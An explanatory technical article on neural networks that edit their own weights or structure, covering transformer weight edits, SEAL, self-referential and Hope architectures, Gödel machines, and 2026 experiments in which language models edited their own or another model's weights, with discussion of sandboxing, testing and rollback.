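# Neural networks that modify their own weights, attention heads and layers, with sandboxing and rollback as safeguards

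## What a network changes when it changes itself

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network. During training, an optimiser makes many small adjustments, each following a gradient, which is a calculation of how to change every weight to reduce the network's error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed for as long as people use the network. A self-modifying network can read and change its own stored weights or the layout of its parts, and the changed version then replaces the old one.

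Language models that change themselves by their own reasoning are very new. In November 2026, two preprints, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues) and *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li), reported models of 27 billion weights that wrote changes to themselves without gradient training and then solved somewhat more mathematics problems. Both preprints started with openly available Qwen models.

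### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that processes text as small pieces called tokens. For each position, the model keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers known as the residual stream. A stack of layers updates this vector in turn; the 27-billion-weight model in Fan and colleagues' experiments has 64 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there.

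For a single position, with x the stream as it enters the layer and y the stream as it leaves, one layer computes

a = x + Σᵢ Oᵢhᵢ

y = a + M₂ φ(M₁ norm(a))

Here hᵢ is what head i has collected, and Oᵢ is the matrix through which that head writes to the stream. M₁ and M₂ are the two matrices of the MLP, φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. What a head collects is a weighted average over the current position and the ones before it:

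hᵢ = Σₛ pᵢ(s) Vᵢ norm(xₛ), with pᵢ(s) proportional to exp(Qᵢ norm(x) · Kᵢ norm(xₛ) / √d)

where xₛ is the stream at position s and d is the length of the two vectors in the dot product. Qᵢ and Kᵢ settle where the head looks, Vᵢ what it picks up there, and Oᵢ where in the stream the result lands.

The Qwen models in both preprints use ordinary attention in only some of their layers. The other layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of attention that needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of the earlier text instead of comparing positions pair by pair. Each of these layers still writes to the residual stream through one attention output matrix and one MLP output matrix, and much of the editing changes those two matrices.

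This addition makes a network easier to alter. If an editor weakens or removes one unit, the rest of the network still runs, although every later layer then receives a different stream from the one it received in training. Because x and y have the same length, an engineer can also skip a layer or run it twice without reshaping any matrices.

### Scale, prune, shift, rewire

A weight edit adds a matrix ΔW to an existing weight matrix W. In principle ΔW can be any matrix of the same shape, but four simple operations cover many edits.

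Scaling a component multiplies its output by a number. Replacing Oᵢ with 0.5Oᵢ, for example, halves what head i contributes. Pruning removes the output altogether, for instance by setting Oᵢ to zero. Shifting adds a constant. Fan and colleagues' largest gain came from a shift that added 0.5 to the time-step bias of every Gated DeltaNet layer, a constant that helps set how fast the running summary fades. Rewiring changes what a component reads from or writes to. For example, layer 9 might read the stream as it stood before layer 8, so that the two layers work in parallel instead of in sequence.

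Scaling can also apply to one direction within a component's output. Let u be a unit vector in the residual stream's space. The projection edit replaces W with W − αuuᵀW. For any input z, the output Wz loses a fraction α of its part along u and keeps the part perpendicular to u. In one of Fan and colleagues' sessions, the model wrote such an edit for layer 8 with α = 0.05. There, u pointed along the difference between the average residual stream in answers that reached a conclusion and in answers that ran out of tokens. With α = 1, this edit would prune the direction completely.

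The projection edit subtracts a column of numbers times a row, so it can be stored as two vectors. Zhang and Li kept every edit in the more general form BA, the product of two thin matrices, which engineers call a low-rank edit or LoRA. They capped the rank (the number of column-times-row terms) at 64, and the size of each edit at a tenth of the size of the matrix it altered.

Some edits fit none of the four operations. When Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy with noise, the model's repair clipped every weight larger than fifteen times the typical magnitude in the matrices it edited.

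### Weights, structure and harness

People use "self-modification" for changes at quite different levels, and the evidence for one level says little about another.

Fan and colleagues define an edit as replacing some tensors (arrays of weights) with tensors of the same shape. This gives a workable way to distinguish changes to weights from changes to structure. If every matrix keeps its shape and the program runs them in the same order, only the weights have changed. Altering the number of heads or layers, or the connections between them, changes the structure. Both kinds of change can have the same effect on a network's answers. For example, setting Oᵢ to zero is a weight edit and deleting head i's matrices from the file is a structural one, but the resulting networks differ only in size and give the same answers.

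The distinction is still worth keeping for a theoretical reason. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) sort self-modification into five kinds, one of which, architectural, covers changes to wiring, routing, depth and width. An architecture determines the family of functions a network can compute. Changing the weights selects another function from that family, whereas adding layers can enlarge the family. The paper proves that a self-modifying learner keeps its worst-case guarantee of learning from examples if and only if a single finite limit bounds the capacity of every family it can reach. Capacity is roughly the number of distinct patterns a family can fit.

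The theorem is of little numerical use to anyone editing a language model. Its margin of error grows with the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of validation examples. If capacity is at least roughly the number of weights, then 27 billion weights and 500 validation problems give a margin in the thousands, when the largest possible error is 1. The warning about unlimited growth still seems sound, because a network that can keep enlarging itself can keep fitting the data it has while learning less that carries over to new cases.

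A harness is the prompts, tools and control code around a model whose weights stay frozen. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent's changes included better editing tools and better handling of long inputs. The language model inside it, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handcrafted procedure to generate its changes, and *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable too.

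Those gains are large, and changing the harness may well remain easier than changing the network. But a system that changes only its harness leaves the network as it was, and an engineer can restore the old system by deleting the new code. In the strict sense, a network modifies itself only when it changes its own weights or structure.

### Which copy changes

The idea of a machine that rewrites its own instructions is about as old as the stored-program computer. In his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, given to the London Mathematical Society, Alan Turing asked for a machine that can learn from experience. He remarked that letting it alter its own instructions would provide the mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far". Fan and colleagues use the passage as their epigraph but leave out that clause, which is the more useful part because a machine that can change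 its own instructions still has to find a change worth making. Turing went on to warn against expecting it to build up very many instructions unaided.

A year later, in the report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing called talk of a machine modifying itself "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. A complete description of a machine already includes whatever it will do to its own memory, so in that sense the machine never changes. He thought the phrase was useful only when someone has carefully divided the machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones. This division is easy to draw for a language model because producing text doesn't change its weights, so the self-modifying operations are those that write to the stored weights.

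In practice, the running model, called the editor here, usually edits a stored copy of its weights. During Fan and colleagues' sessions, the editor's own weights never change, and the edit takes effect only in the test runs that the editor requests. If the editor submits the edit, the edited version replaces the model in use. Zhang and Li ran seven copies of the current model to reason and answer test problems, while an eighth processor held another copy for inspection and for merging the accepted edit. A close parallel in ordinary software is a compiler that compiles the source code of its own next version.

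A network can also edit a different model. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a frontier model edited a much smaller one. Weight-space programming is the general name for a language model reading and writing weights directly, without gradients. It is called self-rewriting when the weights are the model's own.

The two preprints differ in which model makes the next edit, and this matters for any claim about recursive improvement. Zhang and Li's merged model becomes the editor for the next generation, so the changes accumulate. Each of Fan and colleagues' sessions starts from the original weights, and a newly submitted edit replaces the previous one instead of building on it. Their model in use improved over eight sessions, but the original model made every edit.

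### The cycle of change

A careful scheme for self-modification goes through a cycle, and Zhang and Li's system shows most of it at work.

1. Propose. The editor looks for a weakness and a change that might cure it. Zhang and Li's model first answers 500 fresh mathematics problems four times each. It then has up to 30 rounds of tool use in which to study its right and wrong answers and its own weights.
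2. Build in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks, data and computing resources a program can reach. The editor hands over a short program, and the system runs that program again from scratch to construct the edit.
3. Test. The edited and the unedited model answer the same problems with the same random seeds, and the editor never reads those problems.
4. Accept or discard. Eight editing sessions produce up to eight candidates. The system keeps the one with the largest gain, provided the gain is above zero, and otherwise leaves the weights as they were.
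5. Deploy. The system merges the edit into the weights and the new version takes over.
6. Monitor. Operators watch the new version for faults that the tests missed.
7. Roll back. If a fault appears, operators return the running system to a snapshot, an exact stored copy of earlier weights.

Both preprints focus on the steps up to an edit's acceptance. They test edited models on fixed problem sets and treat reversal as an available option. Zhang and Li note that each accepted edit is a stored program plus a low-rank tensor, which a person can audit or revert, and Fan and colleagues compare undoing an edit to reverting a commit in version control.

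### From proof to test

The strictest rule anyone has proposed for accepting a change is mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains problem-solving code, a set of axioms and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof, until it proves that making a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The program then runs that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

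If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later. A rewrite that beats leaving the code alone is therefore the best one available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck at a local maximum, a state that every small change would make worse.

The machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time will also miss many proofs that do exist. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that the Gödel machine had still not been implemented after ten years. It added that the search for rewrites would probably take too much computation to be feasible, and that a proof would have to cover all later rewrites as well. Proving that a rewrite raises a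 stated utility also does not prove that the agent can now solve tasks beyond the resources it has, a distinction made in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

Proving that a change will help is even harder with a trained network. To prove that weakening one direction at layer 8 by 5% will make a model solve more mathematics problems, someone would need axioms about which problems people will pose and a tractable account of how 27 billion parameters turn a problem into an answer. Nobody has either. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example from the harness. Even an extra testing tool, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent, may confuse the agent if the tool was tuned to a different setup. They call proof impossible in practice and run a benchmark instead, and both weight-editing preprints also rely on tests.

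A test measures performance only on the problems it contains, and a system that relies on tests instead of proof loses the guarantee that it will not get stuck at a local maximum. To compensate, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every agent that still runs and can still edit code, including mediocre ones, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one several steps later. Zhang and Li merge only edits that immediately raise the score, so their method cannot pass through a temporarily worse model to reach a better one.

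Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a better coding score means a better self-modifier, which is at least plausible because their agent modifies itself by writing code. But the two weight-editing preprints score their models on mathematics, and a higher score there is not by itself evidence that a model has become better at editing weights.

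## Three ways a model's own output can change its weights

A language model outputs text, but its weights are arrays of numbers, so to change itself it needs a procedure for getting from one to the other. Researchers have built three. The model can write training material, from which gradient descent computes the new weights. Certain layers can compute changes to their own weights while the network processes its input. The model can also write a program that computes the new weights, as in the two preprints of November 2026. The procedure determines how much of the change comes from the model itself and whether anyone can test the change before it takes effect.

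### Training on self-written material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present SEAL, a system in which a language model learns to write its own training material. They call each piece a self-edit, though it is text rather than a change to the weights. In their main experiment, the model reads a passage from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions, and lists statements that follow from it.

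Let θ be the model's current weights, C the passage and SE the self-edit. The model reads C and writes SE. Ordinary fine-tuning on SE then produces adapted weights

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given text. The fine-tuning adjusts only a LoRA of rank 32, so the base weights stay as they were. Next, the adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score decides the reward. For each passage the model writes five self-edits, the system fine-tunes on each of them under three random seeds, and only the self-edit with the best average earns a reward of 1. The others get 0.

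SEAL then drops the unrewarded self-edits and fine-tunes the model on the rest, which makes it more likely to write similar self-edits for new passages. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, but found the training unstable. One difficulty is that rewards become outdated as the weights change. A self-edit that taught the model something in the last round may teach the updated model nothing, so each round has to start with new self-edits. One round on 50 passages took 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two H100 processors.

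After two rounds, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, was tested on 974 questions about 200 new passages. It was trained on one passage at a time in one version of the test and on all 200 in a single training run in the other.

| Training material | Correct, one passage at a time (%) | Correct, 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
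| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone achieved almost nothing. Restating the passage helped even before any reinforcement learning, and learning to write better statements added another 7.3 points in the single-passage version. In that version, SEAL led GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by about seven questions, which is too few to rank the two. With all the passages together, it led by about 43.

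In this experiment the model wrote the text, but people chose the learning rate, the rank and the number of passes over the data. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), reused these settings.

A smaller experiment did give the model control of the settings. It used ARC, a benchmark of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. A Llama model with 1 billion weights chose the learning rate, the number of training passes, the kinds of transformed examples to train on, and whether to train on the whole text or only on the answers. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, 29 of its 40 attempts (72.5%) on eight new puzzles led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and a hand-tuned configuration solved all eight. The task was therefore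 much easier than ARC as a whole, because good settings were known to exist.

SEAL normally starts each trial from a clean copy of the model. Zhang and Li point out that it discards the adapted weights after each episode, leaving a model that writes better self-edits. In a separate experiment, Zweiger and colleagues kept the adapted weights. They updated the model on a series of passages, one at a time, and retested it on all the earlier passages after each update. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually as edits accumulated, but didn't collapse. Each score had a standard error of around three points, so the size of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. SEAL's reward doesn't discourage forgetting, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising it or restricting new edits to directions that don't disturb earlier knowledge.

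Later systems let a model make more of the training decisions, though not always the model being trained. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Hexo Labs, uses one agent to improve another. The supervising agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the working agent on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After each run, the supervisor reads the full log and either rewrites the working agent's harness or picks a reinforcement-learning algorithm and uses it to train that agent's weights through a LoRA.

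On LawBench, where the agent must match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges, harness changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and weight training then raised it to 70.1%. Some of that last 20-point gain may come from fitting the test cases, because the system ran the model's programs on them during training. The programs were also conventional text classifiers, so it is doubtful that the new weights hold much legal knowledge, as opposed to skill in writing classifiers. Scoring on the test matters less when the only goal is one good result, as on a GPU-programming task where SIA's best program ran in 1,017 microseconds, against 1,161 for the previous best. On both tasks, Claude directed the training of gpt-oss, so SIA is not self-modification in the strict sense.

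MASS, a 2026 system for multi-agent self-supervision, lets weight changes accumulate. By Zhang and Li's account, it trains a LoRA on attempts that the model has evaluated itself, merges the LoRA, and continues with the updated model. Self-evaluation removes a restriction of SEAL, which needs questions with reference answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues are sceptical of self-evaluation in general because a model can't reward an improvement that it can't recognise. However, they propose a partial version for SEAL, in which the model would write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context.

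### Layers that change while the network reads

In all of these systems, training is a separate stage that someone has to start. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, revived an idea from the 1990s that does away with this stage. Gradient descent sets the starting values of a weight matrix, and from then on the matrix changes itself with every input. Given an input x, the current matrix W computes

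(y, k, q, β) = W φ(x)

v̄ = W φ(k), v = W φ(q)

W_new = W + s(β) (v − v̄) φ(k)ᵀ

Here y is the ordinary output, k and q are two more vectors, called the key and the query, and β is a number. The function φ is softmax, which turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to 1, and s maps β to a rate between 0 and 1.

The vector v̄ is what the matrix currently returns for the key, and v is what it should return. The last line moves the response part of the way from v̄ to v, which is called the delta rule. Suppose φ(k) = (1, 0), v̄ = (1, 0), v = (0, 2) and the rate is 0.5. The new matrix then returns (0.5, 1) for that key, which is halfway. Because W produced the key, the new value and the rate, it determines which of its responses to change, what to move that response toward and how far to move it. Irie and colleagues tested the method on learning from a few examples and on a set of computer-generated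 games, and got competitive results.

The Qwen models in the two November preprints already contain a weaker form of this. The running summary in a Gated DeltaNet layer is a matrix that the delta rule updates at every token. The matrices that produce the keys and values stay fixed, so the rule for updating the summary doesn't change.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, a paper from Google, let the rule change too. In their architecture, Hope, small networks that they call memories produce the keys, the values, a learning rate η and a retention factor α. Each memory M also computes its own target, v̂ = M(v), from the current value v. For Behrouz and colleagues, this last feature is what makes the network self-modifying. Without it, the memories would still adapt to the text, but all towards the same given values. In the simplest case, where a memory is a single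 matrix, the update is

M_new = M(αI − ηkkᵀ) − η(Mk − v̂)kᵀ

with I the identity matrix. A factor α below 1 makes everything in the memory fade a little, the term ηkkᵀ erases part of what it holds under the key k, and the rest moves its response to k towards the target. To save time, Hope cuts the text into chunks and computes the keys, targets and gradients for a whole chunk from the memory as it stood when the previous chunk ended. Hardware can then process each chunk in parallel.

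This update can become unstable. For a key k of length 1 and a chunk of one token, the formula gives a new response to k of (α − 2η)Mk + ηv̂. If η is larger than (1 + α)/2, the factor α − 2η falls below −1, and repeated updates on the same key swing the response back and forth by growing amounts. The learning rate η must therefore be kept in range, since it comes from a memory that is also changing. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-referential part of Hope to image networks, reports that the unconstrained update hinders stability there and adds a scheme to control the step size.

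A chain of MLP blocks that learn at different speeds follows these memories. A block with chunk size C accumulates its gradient steps and updates its weights once every C tokens. The MLP of an ordinary transformer is the special case that never updates. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but retain less of what they have learned. In one of several variants, a block's weights return to their starting values when its stretch of text ends.

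Behrouz and colleagues compared Hope with other architectures, using models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Hope averaged 58.0% over eight language and common-sense tasks. Titans, an earlier design from the same line of work, averaged 56.8%, TTT (test-time training) averaged 55.6%, and a modern transformer averaged 53.4%. A TTT layer keeps a small model as its running state and trains that model on the text as it arrives.

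Researchers also use "test-time training" for a different method, in which a model is briefly fine-tuned on the task at hand just before it answers. SEAL's puzzle experiment uses this method, and SIA borrows its training objective from a 2026 method of the same kind. These runs produce an ordinary LoRA. By contrast, Behrouz and colleagues note that what a TTT layer learns from a text is lost once the text is removed from the context.

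Hope's advantage over transformers depends on the task. Transformers do much better at finding one item among many similar ones, probably because attention can look back at every token, whereas Hope has to compress the text into a memory of fixed size. When searching 16,000 tokens for one of several marked lines, a transformer succeeded 61.4% of the time and Hope 14.8%. On the simpler task of finding a passkey in a text of the same length, Hope succeeded every time and the transformer 79.8% of the time.

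Hope also solved problems that require a running tally, such as checking whether a string contains an even number of ones. The transformer failed at these problems. Irie and colleagues' matrix solved them too, but its training can't run in parallel, which makes it hard to scale.

Hope looks more promising than SEAL at avoiding forgetting. When a model learned two languages from context, one after the other, ordinary in-context learning lost nearly all its gains. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory came close to the score that in-context learning reaches on one language at a time.

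Behrouz and colleagues also removed Hope's components one at a time. Removing the self-updating memory for values lowered average accuracy the most, from 58.1% to 55.1%, while removing the multi-speed blocks lowered it by 0.8 points. The self-modifying part therefore seems to contribute, at least in models of this size, which are small by current standards.

### Writing the numbers directly

*Towards Self-Editing Models*, an undated post by one of SEAL's co-authors, describes a more ambitious goal, a model that edits itself the way a script might rewrite its own source file after each run. One of its proposals is to treat some of the model's output as instructions that an interpreter would turn into changes to the weights or the structure. The difficulties it lists include keeping such edits valid and preventing runaway change. The two preprints of November 2026 come close to this proposal,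 with instructions written in ordinary Python.

The model's program computes the new numbers from things the model can measure, such as the average output of a layer on its right and wrong answers. The projection edit W − αuuᵀW shows how little arithmetic this can take. Let

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], u = (0.6, 0.8), α = 0.5

The row uᵀW = (1.2, 0.8) gives what W writes along u for each of the two input coordinates. Multiplying the column u by this row gives uuᵀW = [[0.72, 0.48], [0.96, 0.64]]. Subtracting half of that from W leaves

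W′ = [[1.64, −0.24], [−0.48, 0.68]]

Now uᵀW′ = (0.6, 0.4), which is half of uᵀW. Both matrices write the same amount along the perpendicular direction n = (0.8, −0.6), since nᵀW = nᵀW′ = (1.6, −0.6). For the input (1, 1), W outputs (2, 1), whose part along u is 2, while W′ outputs (1.4, 0.2), whose part along u is 1.

The edit did only one thing, but it changed all four entries of the matrix. It would be hard to tell what the edit did by comparing the weights before and after, but the vector u and the number α describe it completely.

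The edit weakens only what this one matrix writes to the residual stream. Other layers may also write along u, so an editor may need to repeat the projection elsewhere. Zhang and Li's example program applies it to both output matrices in layers 44, 48 and 52. In each layer, u is the normalised difference between the average MLP outputs on wrong and right answers. If the edit makes the reference answers to some practice problems less likely, the program halves the edit.

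The size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate its effect. Engineers usually measure size by the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By that measure, the example changes W by 32%, well above Zhang and Li's limit of 10%. But in a real model, u is one direction among thousands. If a matrix writes about equally strongly along 5,000 directions, removing one changes the matrix by only 1/√5000, or 1.4%. The limit therefore rules out broad changes but still allows an editor to delete a single direction entirely.

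Singular-value scaling starts from the matrix's own structure instead of a direction that the editor has chosen. Every matrix equals a sum of simple terms,

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

in which each term detects one input direction vᵢ and writes along one output direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ, the singular value. Multiplying the strengths by factors fᵢ amounts to the edit

ΔW = Σᵢ (fᵢ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

In the example matrix, the singular directions are the two coordinate axes and the singular values are 2 and 1. Scaling the larger value by 0.9 gives [[1.8, 0], [0, 1]]. When u is one of the uᵢ, a projection with strength α is equivalent to setting fᵢ to 1 − α. The direction (0.6, 0.8) lies between the axes, so the projection changed both terms and produced the off-diagonal numbers.

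An editor can also add a new response. The edit αdkᵀ/‖k‖² adds αd to a matrix's output when the input is k, has a smaller effect when the input partly resembles k, and has none when the input is perpendicular to k. Like the delta-rule update, it is a column times a row, with the key as the row. Hope makes such a change for each piece of text it reads, whereas an editor makes it once, on purpose, and can check it first.

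Clipping works on individual entries. With a limit c, any entry above c becomes c, any entry below −c becomes −c, and the rest stay as they are. This suited the damaged copy in Fan and colleagues' repair experiment, because they had overwritten eight rows of one MLP output matrix with random values spread 200 times as widely as the ordinary entries. Those rows feed eight of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. A limit of 15 times the ordinary spread clips about 94% of the random values and leaves almost all undamaged weights alone. Clipping can't recover the lost values, so the eight rows still contain noise afterwards, but it is more than ten times weaker.

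A repair like this would exceed Zhang and Li's size limit many times over, because it removes the noise that makes up most of the damaged matrix's size. The limit is sensible for improving an undamaged model, but it would block this kind of repair.

The simplest edit of all, a bias shift, turns Wz + b into Wz + b + δ. It can still have complicated effects if the bias sits inside a nonlinear function, as the time-step bias that Fan and colleagues' model raised by 0.5 does. From one token to the next, the running summary in a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps the fraction

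exp(−A · softplus(a + b)), with softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ)

where a depends on the token, A is a positive number fixed in training, and b is the bias. A higher b makes the summary fade faster. If a + b is far below zero, adding 0.5 multiplies the rate of fading by about 1.65. If it is far above zero, the shift adds 0.5A to the rate. One lasting change to a constant thus alters how the layer's temporary memory behaves on every later text.

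Some changes to a network's weights leave its function unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. One is adding the same constant to all the scores from which a model picks its next token, because softmax cancels the constant. Another is reordering the units inside an MLP along with their connections. Fan and colleagues ruled out a related shortcut, edits that only rescale a whole tensor, because they reasoned that such edits would act like a change in sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

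### What can be tested, bounded or reset

SEAL's fine-tuning and Zhang and Li's programs both produce a LoRA, a file separate from the base weights. Operators can load the LoRA onto a copy of the model, measure its effects, and delete it if they don't like the results, all before anyone uses the edited model.

The two methods differ in what a reviewer can learn without running the model. A self-edit in SEAL is a list of plain statements that a person can check for truth. But training on the same list can produce different weights, and better or worse results, from run to run, which is why Zweiger and colleagues averaged over three seeds. The trained LoRA therefore needs testing even after a reviewer approves the text. A program that computes an edit directly gives the same result each time it runs on the same weights, so anyone can rebuild the edit and check its rank and size before the model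 answers any questions. The edit's effect on the model's answers still has to be tested, because nobody can tell from a list of several thousand numbers what the direction u stands for.

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, so an edit that did well on the original model needs to be tested again after other edits are made. In SEAL, each update was useful for its own passage, but together the updates gradually made the model forget what it had learned before.

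Hope's weights change whenever it processes text, so there is no finished edit to test, and Turing's division between normal and self-modifying operations doesn't work here. Developers can test the starting weights and the network's behavior after a sample of texts. But the weights at the millionth token depend on everything the network has processed, and in a deployed system much of that comes from users.

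Operators can still limit this process by capping the learning rate, restricting the size of the memories, or freezing the slow blocks. They can also reset everything to its starting values when a conversation ends. With a full reset, Hope poses little more risk to its operators than an ordinary transformer with a very long prompt, because the transformer's record of the conversation also disappears at the end. Behrouz and colleagues class both kinds of adaptation as in-context learning.

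The risk grows if the slow blocks keep their changes from one conversation to the next, which would also make the design useful for continual learning. One user's text would then alter the model that the next user gets, with no test in between. To prevent this, an operator could stop at the end of a chunk, copy the weights and test the copy before letting the changes carry over. This would slow the system down, and the tested copy would be a separate object, like a LoRA.

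## Experiments in which language models edited their own weights

The self-editing experiments of November 2026 followed one in which a large model repaired a much smaller one. On 2 November, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about experiments with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In one of them, Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 800 million weights. Takehi and colleagues listed self-editing as future work, and Fan and colleagues published a preprint on it less than three weeks later.

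### Stopping a small model from looping

On mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, 85 of the first 96 test responses reached the limit.

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a Python environment in which it could read and overwrite the weights, along with practice problems and a budget of 50 forward passes. A forward pass runs a model on some text without calculating any gradient. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. It weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The session took about 20.3 hours, by the account of Инк, a Russian business magazine. IT之家 gives these results:

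| Measure | Before the edit (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), correct | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school word problems), correct | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions), score | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the limit | 93 | 33.1 |

Most of the gain in mathematics came from the model finishing more of its answers. The share that ended before the length limit rose from about 7% to about 67%, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 40 points. At most 72% of the finished answers were correct after the edit, so there is no sign that the model became better at mathematics itself.

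A second model, Gemma 3 270M, served as a control. It rarely looped, and the best edit Astra found for it raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news article, explains that the model's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. According to IT之家's summary, Takehi and colleagues concluded that such edits can remove obstacles to an ability a model already has but can't necessarily create one it lacks.

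The size of the gain also depends on the settings used to sample text from the model. Takehi and colleagues used the same settings before and after the edit, so the comparison was fair for those settings. But *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a critic, Pyke, who found that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. An operator might therefore get part of the benefit by changing a setting instead of editing the weights.

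### A 27-billion-weight model as its own editor

Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a similar task to perform on its own weights. Each session starts with a diagnosis in which the model answers a set of practice problems. The system then reports the model's overall accuracy, how many answers ran out of tokens or ended in repetition, and how often the finished answers were right.

The model then works in turns, writing a short rationale and taking one action in each. It can run Python code that reads and replaces weights, or read the residual stream on texts of its choice. It can also request answers to practice problems from the edited weights, the unedited weights or both. A session allows 200 code runs and 20 forward passes, where one pass covers a whole batch of problems or texts. The Python environment blocks gradients and optimisers, and the instructions are to leave the weights unchanged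 if no edit clearly helps.

The practice problems came from a set of 3,000 mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues kept another 1,000 problems out of every session and used some of them to evaluate the submitted edits.

In a first version of the experiment, the model alone decided whether to submit an edit. Its first session used the full limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, which made every test slow. The model ran only five paired tests, estimated a direction from a single pair of answers, and withdrew its edit.

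Fan and colleagues then ran a session with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left time for 15 paired tests. In the opening diagnosis, 80.5% of answers hit the limit, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but went on too long. It compared the residual streams of finished and unfinished answers, found a clear difference at layer 56, and removed the corresponding direction from the late layers. The edit made performance worse. In one test, it corrected one answer and made six correct ones wrong.

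After eight passes without an improvement, the model moved to layer 8 and wrote a projection edit with a strength of 5%, using a direction estimated from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. The model submitted this edit after three successive tests. The edit corrected 4 answers and spoiled 2 in the first test, corrected 6 and spoiled 5 in the second, and corrected 14 and spoiled 4 in the third.

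On the practice problems from the session's own tests, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6% with a 4,096-token limit. On 490 held-out problems, with eight answers each and a 16,384-token limit, it rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, or about 43 more correct answers out of 3,920. This gain is small but statistically significant. It was likely smaller than the gain on the practice problems because the model had used some of those problems to find the edit, and because many of the answers that the edit helped finish within the shorter limit would probably have finished anyway with four times as many tokens.

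The second version brought larger gains. It let the model compare up to four edits in one forward pass. Before the model submitted an edit, the system also tested that edit once on reserved practice problems, which the model could neither read nor use. The model then decided whether to submit it.

In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Session 2's edit raised accuracy on the 490 held-out problems by 4.0 points, and session 8's raised it by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. The larger gain came from the shift in the time-step bias, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one held-out problem, the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times, while the edited model stopped and answered correctly.

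Every session started from the base weights, so these gains do not accumulate. The 6.6 points come from a single edit and don't include the 4.0 points from session 2. Fan and colleagues plot the accuracy of the model in use as a line that only rises over the eight sessions, but the line shows repeated attempts at the same task, with the best one coming last.

### Repairing a damaged copy

A model may fail to improve itself because it edits badly or because no simple edit would help. To tell these apart, Fan and colleagues created a fault that they knew an edit could remove. They wrote noise into one MLP output matrix, in layer 30 of a copy of the model, which left the copy unable to solve any problem. The undamaged model then acted as the editor. All its readings and test runs came from the damaged copy, and they told it only that some values were corrupted.

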